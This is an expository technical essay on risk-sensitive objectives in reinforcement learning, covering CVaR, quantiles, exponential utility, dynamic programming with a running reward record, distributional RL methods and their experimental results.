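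*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, generalises the point to any score of the form f⁻¹(E[f(X)]), where f is continuous and strictly increasing. The logarithm gives the geometric mean, −1/x gives the harmonic mean, and a positive power gives the corresponding power mean. Because f⁻¹ is also increasing, the score ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility with u = f. A preference that violates the axioms therefore has no representation of this form. The post also describes an objective that is not an expected utility, the geometric mean across people of each person's expected utility. An agent with that objective may strictly prefer a coin toss between two people's favourite outcomes to either outcome for certain.

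The certainty equivalent under exponential utility (the sure sum worth the same as the lottery) also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with f(x) = −exp(−ax). Another score does so if and only if some increasing function of it is linear in the probabilities. No such function exists for CVaR or the quantile, because any increasing function would preserve the reversal between Safe and Safe+, which is impossible for a score that is linear in the probabilities.

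A criterion can have a worst-case reading and still be consistent with expected utility. Chambers and colleagues point out that Hansen and Sargent's economic model of distrust amounts to an exponential transformation of utility. In that model the adversary has no hard limit on how far it shifts the probabilities, but the agent's score includes an added term that grows with the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones (their relative entropy). For Risky with a = 0.01, the adversary's best move raises the chance of $0 from 50% to about 73%. This lowers the mean to about $26.9, and the added term is about $11.1, so the total is $38, exactly the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. An agent that distrusts its probabilities in this way satisfies independence, but one that guards against every distortion up to a fixed limit, as the CVaR maximiser does, violates it.

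## Mathematical proofs on pursuing these criteria step by step

The agents so far have made a single choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many in a row, and even a small task has too many plans to compare one by one. For example, two actions and twenty steps give over a million possible sequences. The usual methods avoid comparing them all by working backwards from the end of the task, but this approach fails in its ordinary form for quantiles and CVaR.

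### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest mean return that the agent can still collect from state s onwards. Without discounting, V satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions of { r + Σ p(s′) · V(s′) },

where r is the mean reward for the action and p(s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′. A program fills in V for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. In each state it compares the actions once and keeps the best. This procedure is dynamic programming, and many reinforcement learning algorithms approximate it from experience.

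The program saves work by choosing one action per state, regardless of how the agent got there. It can do so only if earlier chance outcomes do not affect which action is best. They could affect it through the money the agent has already collected, or through branches of the task that could have happened but did not. Neither matters when the objective is the mean, because money already collected adds the same amount to every option, and a branch that did not happen adds a fixed term to the average that later choices cannot change.

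### A plan that the agent later abandons

The coin toss from the previous section becomes a two-step task if the agent chooses after the toss. Heads pays $1,000 and ends the task. Tails leads to a choice between Safe (a sure $40) and Risky (an even chance of $100 or $0).

Before the toss, the agent can plan to take either Safe or Risky. These plans produce the lotteries Safe+ and Risky+, whose CVaRs at 0.5 are 40 and 50, so a CVaR maximiser plans to take Risky. If the coin lands tails, the remaining lotteries are Safe and Risky themselves, with CVaRs of 40 and 0. An agent that applies its criterion again at this point takes Safe and abandons its plan. It has learned nothing that the plan did not allow for, since the plan only covered what to do after tails. A median maximiser also switches, because its scores for Safe and Risky are 40 and 100 before the toss, and 40 and 0 after it.

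The switch happens because "the worst half" refers to different cases at the two times. Before the toss, it consists of all the tails cases, so the agent prefers Risky, which has the higher average payoff after tails. After tails, it consists of only the worse half of the tails cases, or a quarter of the original ones.

Dynamic programming with CVaR in place of the mean would start at the later choice, select Safe, and carry a value of 40 back to the start. The resulting plan would have a CVaR of 40, although another plan has a CVaR of 50. More computation would not help, because each step, taken alone, is already correct.

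CVaR and the quantile fail here because the choice they favor depends on the branch that did not occur. Money already collected doesn't affect that choice, because an extra $1,000 in every outcome raises every CVaR and every quantile by $1,000. Under expected utility with u(w) = √w, the choice depends instead on money already collected. As the first section showed, an agent with this utility takes Safe when it has nothing and Risky when it has $1,000, so it must know how much it has collected.

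| Criterion | Money already collected affects the choice | Branches that did not occur affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | no |
| Exponential utility | no | no |
| Expected utility with √w | yes | no |
| CVaR | no | yes |
| Quantile | no | yes |

An agent with √w is time-consistent as long as it remembers its wealth. A CVaR maximiser may remember everything and still change its mind.

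### What additive rewards presuppose

The reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards, rules out both kinds of dependence. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis but work out which preferences it requires. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, that is, sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and one can define the reward for a step as the rise in utility it brings:

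reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so in a sense the hypothesis follows immediately. However, the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the experience of step t followed by lottery A, and ~ for indifference. The axiom requires, for all lotteries A and B,

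(1/(1 + γ)) (t·A) + (γ/(1 + γ)) B ~ (1/(1 + γ)) (t·B) + (γ/(1 + γ)) A,

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with t. It says that putting step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ.

This is a strong requirement when the outcomes are sums of money. Let t be a step that earns $100, A a further $100 and B a further $0, and set γ = 1. The left-hand side is then an even chance of $200 or $0, and the right-hand side is a sure $100. An agent that satisfies the axiom must be indifferent between them, and therefore risk-neutral.

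Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain a weaker form of reward from a weaker axiom, memorylessness. It states that if two lotteries start from the same state, the agent ranks them in the same way whatever path led to that state. Together with the original four axioms, this holds exactly when utility has the form

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

where τ is the rest of the trajectory, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. To get a plain sum of rewards, one needs the stronger additivity axiom.

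Exponential utility has this form. If step t pays x dollars, then

1 − exp(−a(x + w)) = [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax) · [1 − exp(−aw)],

so r(t) = 1 − exp(−ax) and m(t) = exp(−ax). At a = 0.01, a payment of $100 brings a reward of 0.632 and multiplies all later utility by 0.368. The multiplier works like a discount that depends on how much the agent has just earned. After a loss it exceeds 1, which Bowling and colleagues' axiom does not allow but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's does.

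*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, with one fixed discount factor, no Markov reward has a return equal to an increasing, non-affine transformation of another reward's return. (An affine transformation only scales the return and adds a constant.) This excludes the usual concave utility functions, including exponential ones. It doesn't contradict the formula above, which uses a varying multiplier.

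The result also depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare the imperfect ones properly. If the reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, the question would be nearly trivial, since they show that some Markov reward does this for any given deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The stricter standard seems right for judging a training signal, although it makes the negative results easier to prove.

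Skalse and Abate find similar limits for objectives that do not involve risk. A single Markov reward can replace several reward signals only if the objective is a weighted sum of them. It cannot generally express the goal of maximising the lower of two average scores, or an instruction such as always being able to return to the start, which depends on what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

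### What ordinary dynamic programming can optimise

An objective may still have its own version of the Bellman equation even if no Markov reward expresses it. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which objectives do, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They prove that only the mean and the exponential criterion, in its cautious or risk-seeking version, can be optimised exactly in this way. For a fixed reward r, the exponential version is

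W(s) = max over actions of { r − (1/a) log Σ p(s′) exp(−a · W(s′)) },

where W(s) is the sure sum that the agent values the same as continuing from s, and a is its degree of caution.

In the coin task with a = 0.01, Safe is worth $40 after tails and Risky is worth $38, so the agent chooses Safe, and $40 is the value used for tails when the equation is applied to the previous step. The agent also prefers Safe at the start, when the plan to take Safe is worth $109.3 and the plan to take Risky is worth $107.3.

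The theorem also covers methods that compute the whole distribution of the return in each state, even though CVaR is easy to calculate from a distribution. The agent in the coin task already knew the distributions of Safe and Risky perfectly. It went wrong because it ranked them without considering the heads branch, and a more detailed description of what follows tails does not fix that.

Full distributions do help with evaluating a policy that is already fixed. Marthe and colleagues prove that if a program stores each distribution as N equally weighted points, its error in CVaR after H steps is at most

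H² · Δ / (2Nα),

where Δ is the width of the range of one step's reward. They checked this on a chain of 70 steps, each paying 0 or 1 with equal probability, with N = 1,000. The measured error grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but stayed below the bound by a fairly constant factor. The gap matters, because at α = 0.1 the bound permits an error of 24.5 on a total that lies between 0 and 70.

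Discounting complicates the exponential criterion. If returns at the next step are discounted by γ, a $100 gamble there is equivalent to a $100γ gamble now, so the agent should evaluate it with risk aversion aγ rather than a. The agent can lower its risk aversion by a factor of γ at each step, but then its choice in a given state depends on the time step.

### A running record of the reward

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to maximise the CVaR of the return by adding one number to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this number the stock and update it by

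c′ = (c + r)/γ,

where c is the old stock, r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the stock is the starting stock plus everything earned since. Dividing by γ restates the amount in the units of the next step, so that the stock plus the future return is always proportional to the starting stock plus the total return.

With the stock, the previous section's search over benchmarks also works in a task with several steps. For each benchmark b, the agent starts with a stock of −b, so the stock always measures how far the agent is from the benchmark. Dynamic programming over pairs of state and stock finds the best policy for that b, and an outer search finds the best b.

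In the coin task at α = 0.5, the score of a benchmark b is b minus twice the average shortfall over both sides of the coin.

| Benchmark b | Average shortfall after tails, Safe | Average shortfall after tails, Risky | Choice after tails | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | Safe | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | Safe | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | either | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | Risky | 50 |
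| 1,100 | 1,060 | 1,050 | Risky | −50 |

The highest score is 50, which every benchmark from 100 to 1,000 gives. The corresponding policy, which plain dynamic programming did not find, takes Risky.

The score stays at 40 between b = 40 and b = 80, so an outer search that starts at b = 40 and tries slightly higher and lower benchmarks finds no improvement and may stop there. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead use a grid of benchmarks and prove that a fine enough grid comes as close to the best CVaR as one likes. They do not specify how wide the grid should be, which depends on the task.

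The stock matters more when the agent earns money along the way. Suppose tails sometimes pays $60 before the choice. An agent with b = 100 then has a stock of −40. Safe brings it exactly to the benchmark, while Risky falls short by $40 half the time, so it chooses Safe. With a stock of −100, it chooses Risky. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot choose differently in these two cases. Training methods that adjust a policy directly from the returns of whole episodes can optimize for CVaR without a Bellman equation, but they may be unable to learn the best policy if the policy has no access to the running total.

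Stock augmentation does not make CVaR time-consistent. The agent sticks to its plan because it keeps the benchmark it chose at the start, and with a fixed benchmark it is an expected utility maximiser. If it recomputed the best benchmark after tails, it would choose 40 and take Safe. The agent therefore needs to commit to its original benchmark as well as have a memory. Without that commitment, it changes its plan in the way that money-pump arguments exploit.

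### Which objectives become optimisable

Ávila Pires and colleagues extend the method from CVaR to a general class of objectives. Their program stores a distribution of future returns for every pair of state and stock. In each round, it selects the action whose distribution of stock plus return has the highest score K, where K can be any rule that assigns a number to a distribution. They prove that this works under the following conditions.

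- Indifference to mixtures. If one replaces the lotteries that may follow a chance event with others that score at least as high, the score of the whole mixture must not fall.
- Indifference to the discount factor. Multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse a ranking.
- Lipschitz continuity, for tasks that may go on for ever. A small shift in the outcomes must cause at most a proportionally small change in the score.

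In a task with n steps, n rounds produce an optimal policy. In an endless task with discounting, the bound on the loss is multiplied by γ each round, so at γ = 0.9 it falls to about 1% of its initial value after 44 rounds.

The first two conditions are also necessary. If K violates either, there is a task in which the program starts from the distribution of an optimal policy, selects the actions that look best, and ends up with a worse policy. CVaR violates indifference to mixtures in the coin task. Replacing Risky with Safe after tails raises the score of that branch from 0 to 40 but lowers the overall score from 50 to 40.

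Every expected utility satisfies indifference to mixtures, so the program can use the stock to optimise any expected utility in a task with finitely many steps and no discounting. With discounting, it can optimise only some of them. In the table, x is the stock plus the return.

| Objective | Finite, undiscounted | Finite, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of x | yes | yes | yes |
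| Small average shortfall below 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Small average distance from 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Small average squared distance from 0 | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Probability that x is above 0 | yes | yes | can fail |
| Exponential utility | yes | not in general | not in general |
| CVaR or quantile as K itself | not in general | not in general | not in general |

The row on shortfalls gives CVaR through the search over benchmarks. The row on probabilities covers an agent that tries to exceed a target, and pursuing this objective step by step can fail in endless tasks. Suppose the agent starts with a stock of 0 and can either collect $1 and finish, or wait. Any positive discounted amount counts as success, so waiting any finite number of times before collecting doesn't lower the probability of success. The program may therefore select waiting at every step, and then the agent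 never collects the dollar.

Exponential utility, which Forethought recommends as the ideal for AI systems, needs no stock when there is no discounting, but fails the condition on γ when there is. In 2014, Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder handled a wider range of utility functions by tracking the current discount as well as the discounted total so far.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that in endless discounted tasks, any K with both indifference to mixtures and Lipschitz continuity must be an expected utility. They don't know whether Lipschitz continuity is strictly necessary for pursuing K step by step, so a few exotic objectives that are not expected utilities might still qualify. At least one does in finite tasks: let K be 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. This K is not an expected utility, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing a dollar gets the same score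 as certain ruin. But improving one branch can never lower the score of the whole, which is all that indifference to mixtures requires. Independence also requires a strict improvement in one branch to make the whole strictly better, and K fails this when another branch already contains a possible loss.

An expected-utility objective that meets the conditions can also be converted back into an ordinary reward, but objectives that are not expected utilities cannot. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the change in f(c), where f is the utility function and c is the stock. This is Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward, with the history summarised by one number, the stock. For CVaR with b = 100, the agent is rewarded for each dollar up to $100 and for none after that. After tails, Safe earns a reward of 40 and Risky earns 50 on average, so a standard mean-maximising algorithm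 chooses Risky. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result does not apply, because the reward can now depend on the stock.

### Judging once or at every step

CVaR as used so far is a static criterion: it scores the total return once, from the start. One can get time consistency more directly by applying the risk measure again at every step. The resulting nested criterion has its own Bellman equation, with CVaR in place of the average:

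N(s) = max over actions of { r + CVaR_α of N(s′) }.

According to *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), earlier work proved that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static one repeatedly in this way. In the coin task at α = 0.5, nested CVaR selects Safe after tails, with a value of 40. At the start, tails is the worse half of the outcomes, so the plan is also worth 40, and the agent takes Safe after tails as planned.

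But this consistency changes what the agent is maximising. Under nested CVaR, the plan to take Risky is worth 0, because the calculation takes the worse side of the coin and then the worse half of Risky's outcomes. If a single draw decided the payment, with the same probabilities of $0, $100 and $1,000, nested and static CVaR would both be 50. The nested score therefore depends on when the agent learns the random outcomes, even if the final payments have the same distribution.

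The pessimism also compounds over time. Consider ten fair coin flips, each paying $10 or nothing. The static CVaR at 0.5 is the average of the worst half of the totals, about $37.70. The nested CVaR at 0.5 counts each flip as paying nothing, so it is $0, although the probability of winning nothing in all ten flips is only 1 in 1,024. A designer who wants moderate caution about the total would have to use a much milder level at each step, and the right level would depend on the length of the task.

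Nested criteria make sense if bad intermediate results matter in themselves, for example because a fund must stay solvent every year. If only the final total matters, static CVaR is the appropriate criterion, but it requires the agent to commit to a benchmark. Without discounting, the static and nested versions of the exponential criterion are identical, so there is no need to choose between them.

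### Tracking the risk level instead

The stock can take infinitely many values, so computing a policy for each can be slow. Several research groups tried recording a risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this popular method can give wrong answers for CVaR.

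The method builds on the worst-case reading of CVaR, in which an adversary may raise any probability by a factor of at most 1/α. Suppose a chance event leads to state s with probability p_s, and the adversary changes this probability to z_s. For a fixed policy,

CVaR_α(X) = min over permitted z of Σ z_s · CVaR at level αz_s/p_s of X, given s.

The more the adversary raises a branch's probability, the less it can distort probabilities within that branch, so the risk level there is closer to 1, meaning less risk aversion. In the coin task, the adversary raises the probability of tails from 50% to 100%. The risk level after tails is then 0.5 × (1/0.5) = 1, at which CVaR equals the mean, so the agent should take Risky. The risk level carries the information about the heads branch that plain dynamic programming lost.

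This formula is correct for a fixed policy. Researchers had assumed that they could also find the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and level, inside the minimum. Hau and colleagues refute this with an example at α = 0.5 that has two equally likely states. One pays $10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure $0 and a gamble that loses $50 with probability 0.4 and wins $100 otherwise.

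If the agent takes the sure $0, the worst half of its outcomes is $0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a $50 loss in 20% of all cases and a $10 gain in another 30%, which averages −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error is that the calculation lets the adversary choose a reweighting before the agent acts, so the agent can respond to it. Under CVaR, the agent picks a policy first, and that policy is then evaluated under its worst reweighting. In the calculation, if the adversary gives the state with the choice a weight of 1, the agent gambles and averages $40. At a weight of 0.4, the agent takes the sure $0 there and averages $6. The adversary's best weight is 0.6, which holds the agent to $4. No actual policy achieves this, because the agent cannot respond to a hypothetical reweighting.

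At that weight the two actions are tied, so the calculation gives no reason to avoid the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14. Using a finer grid of risk levels does not help. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that rely on the mistaken step, and note that researchers have applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that the mistake persisted because the formula works for evaluating a policy. Another published decomposition, for a related measure called entropic value-at-risk, fails even for policy evaluation.

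A similar decomposition is correct for quantiles. An agent that wants its τ quantile to be at least t must keep its probability of falling below t under τ. It can divide this allowance for failure among the branches. In the coin task with τ = 0.5, it can give nearly the whole allowance to tails, which lets it fail almost every time the coin lands tails. Risky stays within the allowance because it reaches $100 half the time, and Safe never reaches $100. The agent therefore takes Risky and achieves a 0.5 quantile of $100.

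Here the agent chooses both how to divide the allowance and which action to take. Both choices are maximisations, so their order makes no difference. For CVaR, one step is a maximisation and the other a minimisation, so swapping them can change the answer.

Hau and colleagues also correct an earlier version of the quantile method, which allowed the total probability of failure to equal τ when it must be strictly less. The difference matters when a lottery has only a few possible outcomes. In the coin task, allowing a failure probability of exactly 0.5 would let the agent fail every time after tails, and the method would report a quantile of $1,000 when the best achievable one is $100.

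### How much learning costs

All of these methods assume that the agent knows the probabilities. When it has to learn them by trial and error, researchers measure its performance by regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one over all episodes.

Optimizing CVaR instead of the mean slows learning moderately. Wang, Kallus and Sun extend their lower bound for a single choice among A options to tasks with S states, and prove that any learner's regret over K episodes can be at least of order √(SAK/α) if total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm, which plans with the running record, matches this bound when returns are continuously distributed and guarantees √(SAK)/α otherwise. At α = 0.05, the second guarantee is 20 times the corresponding quantity for the mean. The regret per episode still goes to zero at the usual rate.

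The known guarantee for quantiles is much weaker. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, analyse a learner that keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and plans as if the most favourable one were true. Over T episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they bound its regret by a quantity of the order of

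(2/κ)^(H+1) · H · √(SATH),

up to logarithmic factors. The number κ, at most 1, is a margin that measures how firmly the probabilities pin down the quantile. When κ is small, a slight error in the estimated probabilities can move the quantile a long way.

The bound grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, but exponentially with their length. Even with κ = 0.5 and ten-step episodes, the first factor is about 4 million. Regret in such a task cannot exceed 10 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed more than a hundred trillion episodes. In practice κ will often be far smaller, because by definition it cannot exceed the probability of the rarest total return, which is 1/1,024 for ten fair coin flips.

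Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues regard some dependence on κ as unavoidable but leave open whether the exponential growth is. That growth may come from the proof, because maximising a quantile with a known target means maximising the chance of reaching that target. This is an expected utility problem with a stock, and regret in such problems does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. The difficulty lies in finding the target and converting a small error in probability into an error in dollars. The planning step is also unfinished, since Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave an efficient way of finding the most favourable model to future work.

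## Simulation experiments with agents that learn the whole distribution of returns

Dynamic programming with a running record of the reward works when the agent knows every probability and can keep an entry for every state. Larger tasks usually meet neither condition. In a spacecraft simulator, for example, the craft's position, speed and angle are continuous, and the program learns about the wind only by flying through it. Distributional reinforcement learning learns from such experience an approximate probability distribution of the return for each state and action. The agent can compute a quantile or a CVaR from this distribution as easily as a mean, so many researchers who want an agent to pursue a tail criterion start from these methods.

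### The distributional Bellman equation

The distributional version of the Bellman equation relates whole distributions of returns, where the ordinary version relates only their means:

G(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ · G(S′, A′).

Here G(s, a) is the random return after the agent takes action a in state s, R is the reward for that step, S′ is the next state, and A′ is the action the policy takes there. We get the distribution on the left by multiplying every possible return from each next state by the discount factor γ, adding the reward, and mixing the resulting distributions in proportion to the probabilities of the next states.

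Moghimi and Ku (2025) give a small example in *Beyond CVaR* with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In dollars, the first step pays $2. It leads with probability 60% to a state where the later return is $6, $12 or $14, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and with probability 40% to one where it is $8, $10 or $16, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Discounting halves each later return, and adding the initial $2 gives totals of $5, $8 and $9 on the first branch and $6, $7 and $10 on the second. The total return is therefore $5 with probability 0.6 × 50% = 30%, $6 with probability 0.4 × 40% = 16%, and so on. Its mean is $7.02. Its CVaR at 0.4, the mean of the worst 40% of cases, is $5.25, because those cases are all of the $5 cases and ten percentage points of the $6 cases.

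### Fixed bins and learned quantiles

The example has six possible returns after two steps, and the number can multiply with every further step. Programs therefore store a fixed-size approximation of the distribution.

The categorical method, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, uses a fixed grid of values and learns a probability for each. If the grid has a value every $5, a return of $8 falls between two of them, so the program assigns 40% of its probability to $5 and 60% to $10. The mean is still $8, but the method now represents a certain $8 as a gamble with a standard deviation of about $2.45. This added spread can arise at every step. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland and colleagues (2019) found that it caused the categorical method to overestimate the variance of the return in a chain of states.

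The quantile method, which Dabney and others published in 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the values. It stores N points, each with probability 1/N, and trains the i-th point toward the quantile of level (2i − 1)/(2N). With two points, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75.

A rule called quantile regression moves each point to its place. When a new sample arrives, the program compares it with the current estimate of the τ quantile:

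- if the sample is higher, the estimate rises by (step size) × τ;
- if the sample is lower, the estimate falls by (step size) × (1 − τ).

At level 0.25 with a step size of 4, a sample above the estimate moves it up by 1 and a sample below moves it down by 3. If a share F of samples falls below the estimate, the average movement is (1 − F) × 1 − F × 3 = 1 − 4F, which is zero when F is one quarter. If returns are spread evenly between $0 and $100, an estimate of $40 falls by 0.6 per sample on average, an estimate of $10 rises by 0.6, and an estimate of $25 stays the same on average. Each sample still moves the estimate up or down, so programs shrink the step size over time.

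In a task with several steps, the program learns before the episode ends. It makes each sample by multiplying a point stored for the next state by γ and adding the reward it has just received, so it learns from its own earlier estimates.

The size of the movement depends only on whether the sample was above or below the estimate. A loss of a million dollars moves a point as far as a loss one dollar worse than the estimate. With N points, the lowest has level 1/(2N). If N is 50, that level is 1%, and a disaster with a probability of 0.5% has no effect on where any of the points should be. An agent that computes CVaR from these points would not take the disaster into account.

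Discrete returns cause a different problem. An estimate of the 0.5 quantile of Risky (the lottery with an even chance of $100 or $0) moves up and down equally often anywhere between $0 and $100, so there is no single value for it to settle on. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Huber loss, the usual way of smoothing the update rule, doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and uses a different smoothed rule that does.

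### Which statistics the update preserves

The update for the mean is exact, since the mean of R + γG′ depends on the later return G′ only through its mean. The mean square needs slightly more information. For a fixed reward r,

E[(r + γG′)²] = r² + 2rγ · E[G′] + γ² · E[G′²],

so a program that stores both the mean and the mean square in each state can update both without error. The same is true of the first three moments (the averages of G, G² and G³), the first four, and so on. Rowland and colleagues call such a set of statistics Bellman closed. They prove that, among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the return, essentially only these sets of moments have the property.

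A program that stores only a quantile of each state's return, such as the median, can't always calculate the correct quantile for the state before it. Suppose a step leads to state X with probability 60% and to state Y otherwise, and the stored medians are $0 for X and $100 for Y. If X always pays $0 and Y always pays $100, the median before the step is $0. But X would also have a median of $0 if it paid $0 with probability 60% and $200 otherwise. The step would then yield $0 in only 36% of cases, and the median before it would be $100. The stored medians are the same in both cases, so no update rule that uses them alone can be right in both.

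Rowland and colleagues prove that using enough bins or quantiles can make the average error across the stored statistics arbitrarily small, but they also show that individual statistics may remain inaccurate. Such inaccuracies matter for a tail criterion, which depends on a few statistics at one end of the distribution.

Rowland and colleagues also describe a plausible way of learning expectiles that fails badly. Expectiles are like quantiles, but they come from weighting squared errors asymmetrically instead of absolute errors. If a program treats the expectiles it has learned as sample returns for the next update, the learned distribution shrinks with each step until it is a single point, and an agent relying on it would detect no risk. The researchers fix this by constructing a distribution that has the stored expectiles and sampling from it.

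### From a distribution to an action

Most distributional agents still maximise the mean, so calling an agent "distributional" does not indicate its attitude to risk. QR-DQN, a standard agent built on the quantile method, averages the N points for each action and takes the action with the highest average. After tails in the coin task, it would learn the distributions of both Safe and Risky and then take Risky, which has the higher mean. Researchers adopted distributional methods largely because they achieved higher expected returns than ordinary methods.

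The simplest way to make such an agent cautious is to change how it chooses actions and leave the rest of the program much the same. In 2018 Dabney and others proposed replacing the plain average of the points in the learned distribution with a distorted one, such as the average of the lowest quarter, which is a form of CVaR. The agent then takes the action with the highest CVaR in each state.

In 2022 Lim and Malik pointed out that the resulting policy need not be optimal for either static or nested CVaR. At α = 0.5, the per-step rule takes Safe after tails in the coin task, which matches nested CVaR but not static CVaR, which favours the plan to take Risky. In a second task, the agent chooses between a sure $20 and two fair coin flips that pay $50 for each head. The flips pay $0, $50 or $100 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so their CVaR is $25 and the agent takes them. Nested CVaR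 values each flip at $0 and so favours the $20. Neither criterion describes the agent's choices in both tasks, because the agent considers the whole distribution of future returns, as static CVaR does, but starts afresh at each step.

### What a simulator can test

The objection concerns optimality in principle, and an experimenter can use a simulator to measure how much it matters in a given task. The experimenter has written the reward and can run a finished policy as often as necessary. Hau and colleagues ran each of their policies for 10,000 episodes, so about 2,500 returns per policy fall below the 0.25 quantile. This is a good way to test whether an algorithm optimises its intended criterion, because the score needs no human judgement and the only measurement error comes from chance.

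These experiments don't test whether the reward captures what people care about. If the reward ignores some kind of harm, an excellent CVaR gives no protection against that harm. The agents are also trained and tested in the same simulator, so bad events are exactly as common in testing as in training. Outside a simulator, designers usually know least about the probabilities of rare events, and tail criteria depend most on those probabilities.

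### Static criteria with a larger state

Moghimi and Ku's algorithm optimises static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. It adds the reward collected so far and the current discount to the state and alternates between two steps.

1. It takes the current policy's distribution of total returns and computes from it a concave utility function h.
2. It holds h fixed and trains a policy to maximise the expected value of h(total return).

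The function h extends the shortfall function for CVaR, with one kink for each level in the mixture. For a mixture of half the mean and half CVaR at 0.2, h has slope 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3 below the 0.2 quantile and 0.5 above it. An extra dollar in a good episode still counts, but one in a bad episode counts six times as much.

Each round leaves the objective at least as high as before, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the best policy. In the coin task at α = 0.45, the plan to take Safe yields $40 or $1,000, so its 0.45 quantile is $40. When h has its kink at $40, Safe is again the best choice under h, so the algorithm stays there with a CVaR of 40. The plan to take Risky has a CVaR of about 44.4, and the algorithm would have kept that plan if it had started from it. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that they have no proof that the algorithm converges to the best h. Searching over all starting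 points would solve the problem for CVaR, but they think it would take too much computation for a mixture with many kinks.

The experiments tested the algorithm on three tasks. In the first, the agent decides when to exercise an option to sell an asset. The agents trained at levels 0.2, 0.6 and 1 each did best on the criterion they were trained on, and the more cautious ones exercised the option sooner. In the second task, the agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to its average. The third is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, with random wind added. The table gives means and standard deviations across training runs for the second and third tasks.

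| Trained to maximise | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR 0.5 | Trading: CVaR 0.2 | Lander: mean | Lander: CVaR 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary state (QR-DQN) | 1.40 ± 0.09 | −0.24 ± 0.17 | −1.76 ± 0.27 | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Mean, larger state | 1.43 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | −1.36 ± 0.09 | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| Static CVaR 0.5 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | −0.44 ± 0.05 | 23.3 ± 12.6 | −12.3 ± 11.7 |
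| Per-step CVaR 0.5 | 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | −0.36 ± 0.09 | 21.7 ± 24.1 | −22.4 ± 38.4 |
| Static CVaR 0.2 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | −0.21 ± 0.04 | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| Per-step CVaR 0.2 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.17 ± 0.03 | 18.5 ± 22.1 | −18.8 ± 31.7 |
| Half mean, half static CVaR 0.2 | 1.11 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | −0.68 ± 0.19 | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

In the trading task, the per-step rule does clearly worse than the static method at level 0.5, with a CVaR of 0.14 against 0.27. At level 0.2 its CVaR is at least as good, at −0.17 against −0.21, but its mean return is much lower. So a rule that is wrong in principle may lose little on the criterion it was meant to optimize, depending on the task and the level.

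The Lunar Lander results are harder to interpret. The agent trained on the mean with the larger state had a better CVaR at 0.2 than the agent trained on that criterion, but scores varied so much between training runs that a five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If the gap is real, the likely reason, suggested by Moghimi and Ku, is that CVaR ignores what happens in good episodes, so the agent learns less from them and ends up with a worse policy overall. The agent trained on a mixture of mean and CVaR had the highest CVaR in the table and nearly the highest mean, which fits this explanation but is just as uncertain.

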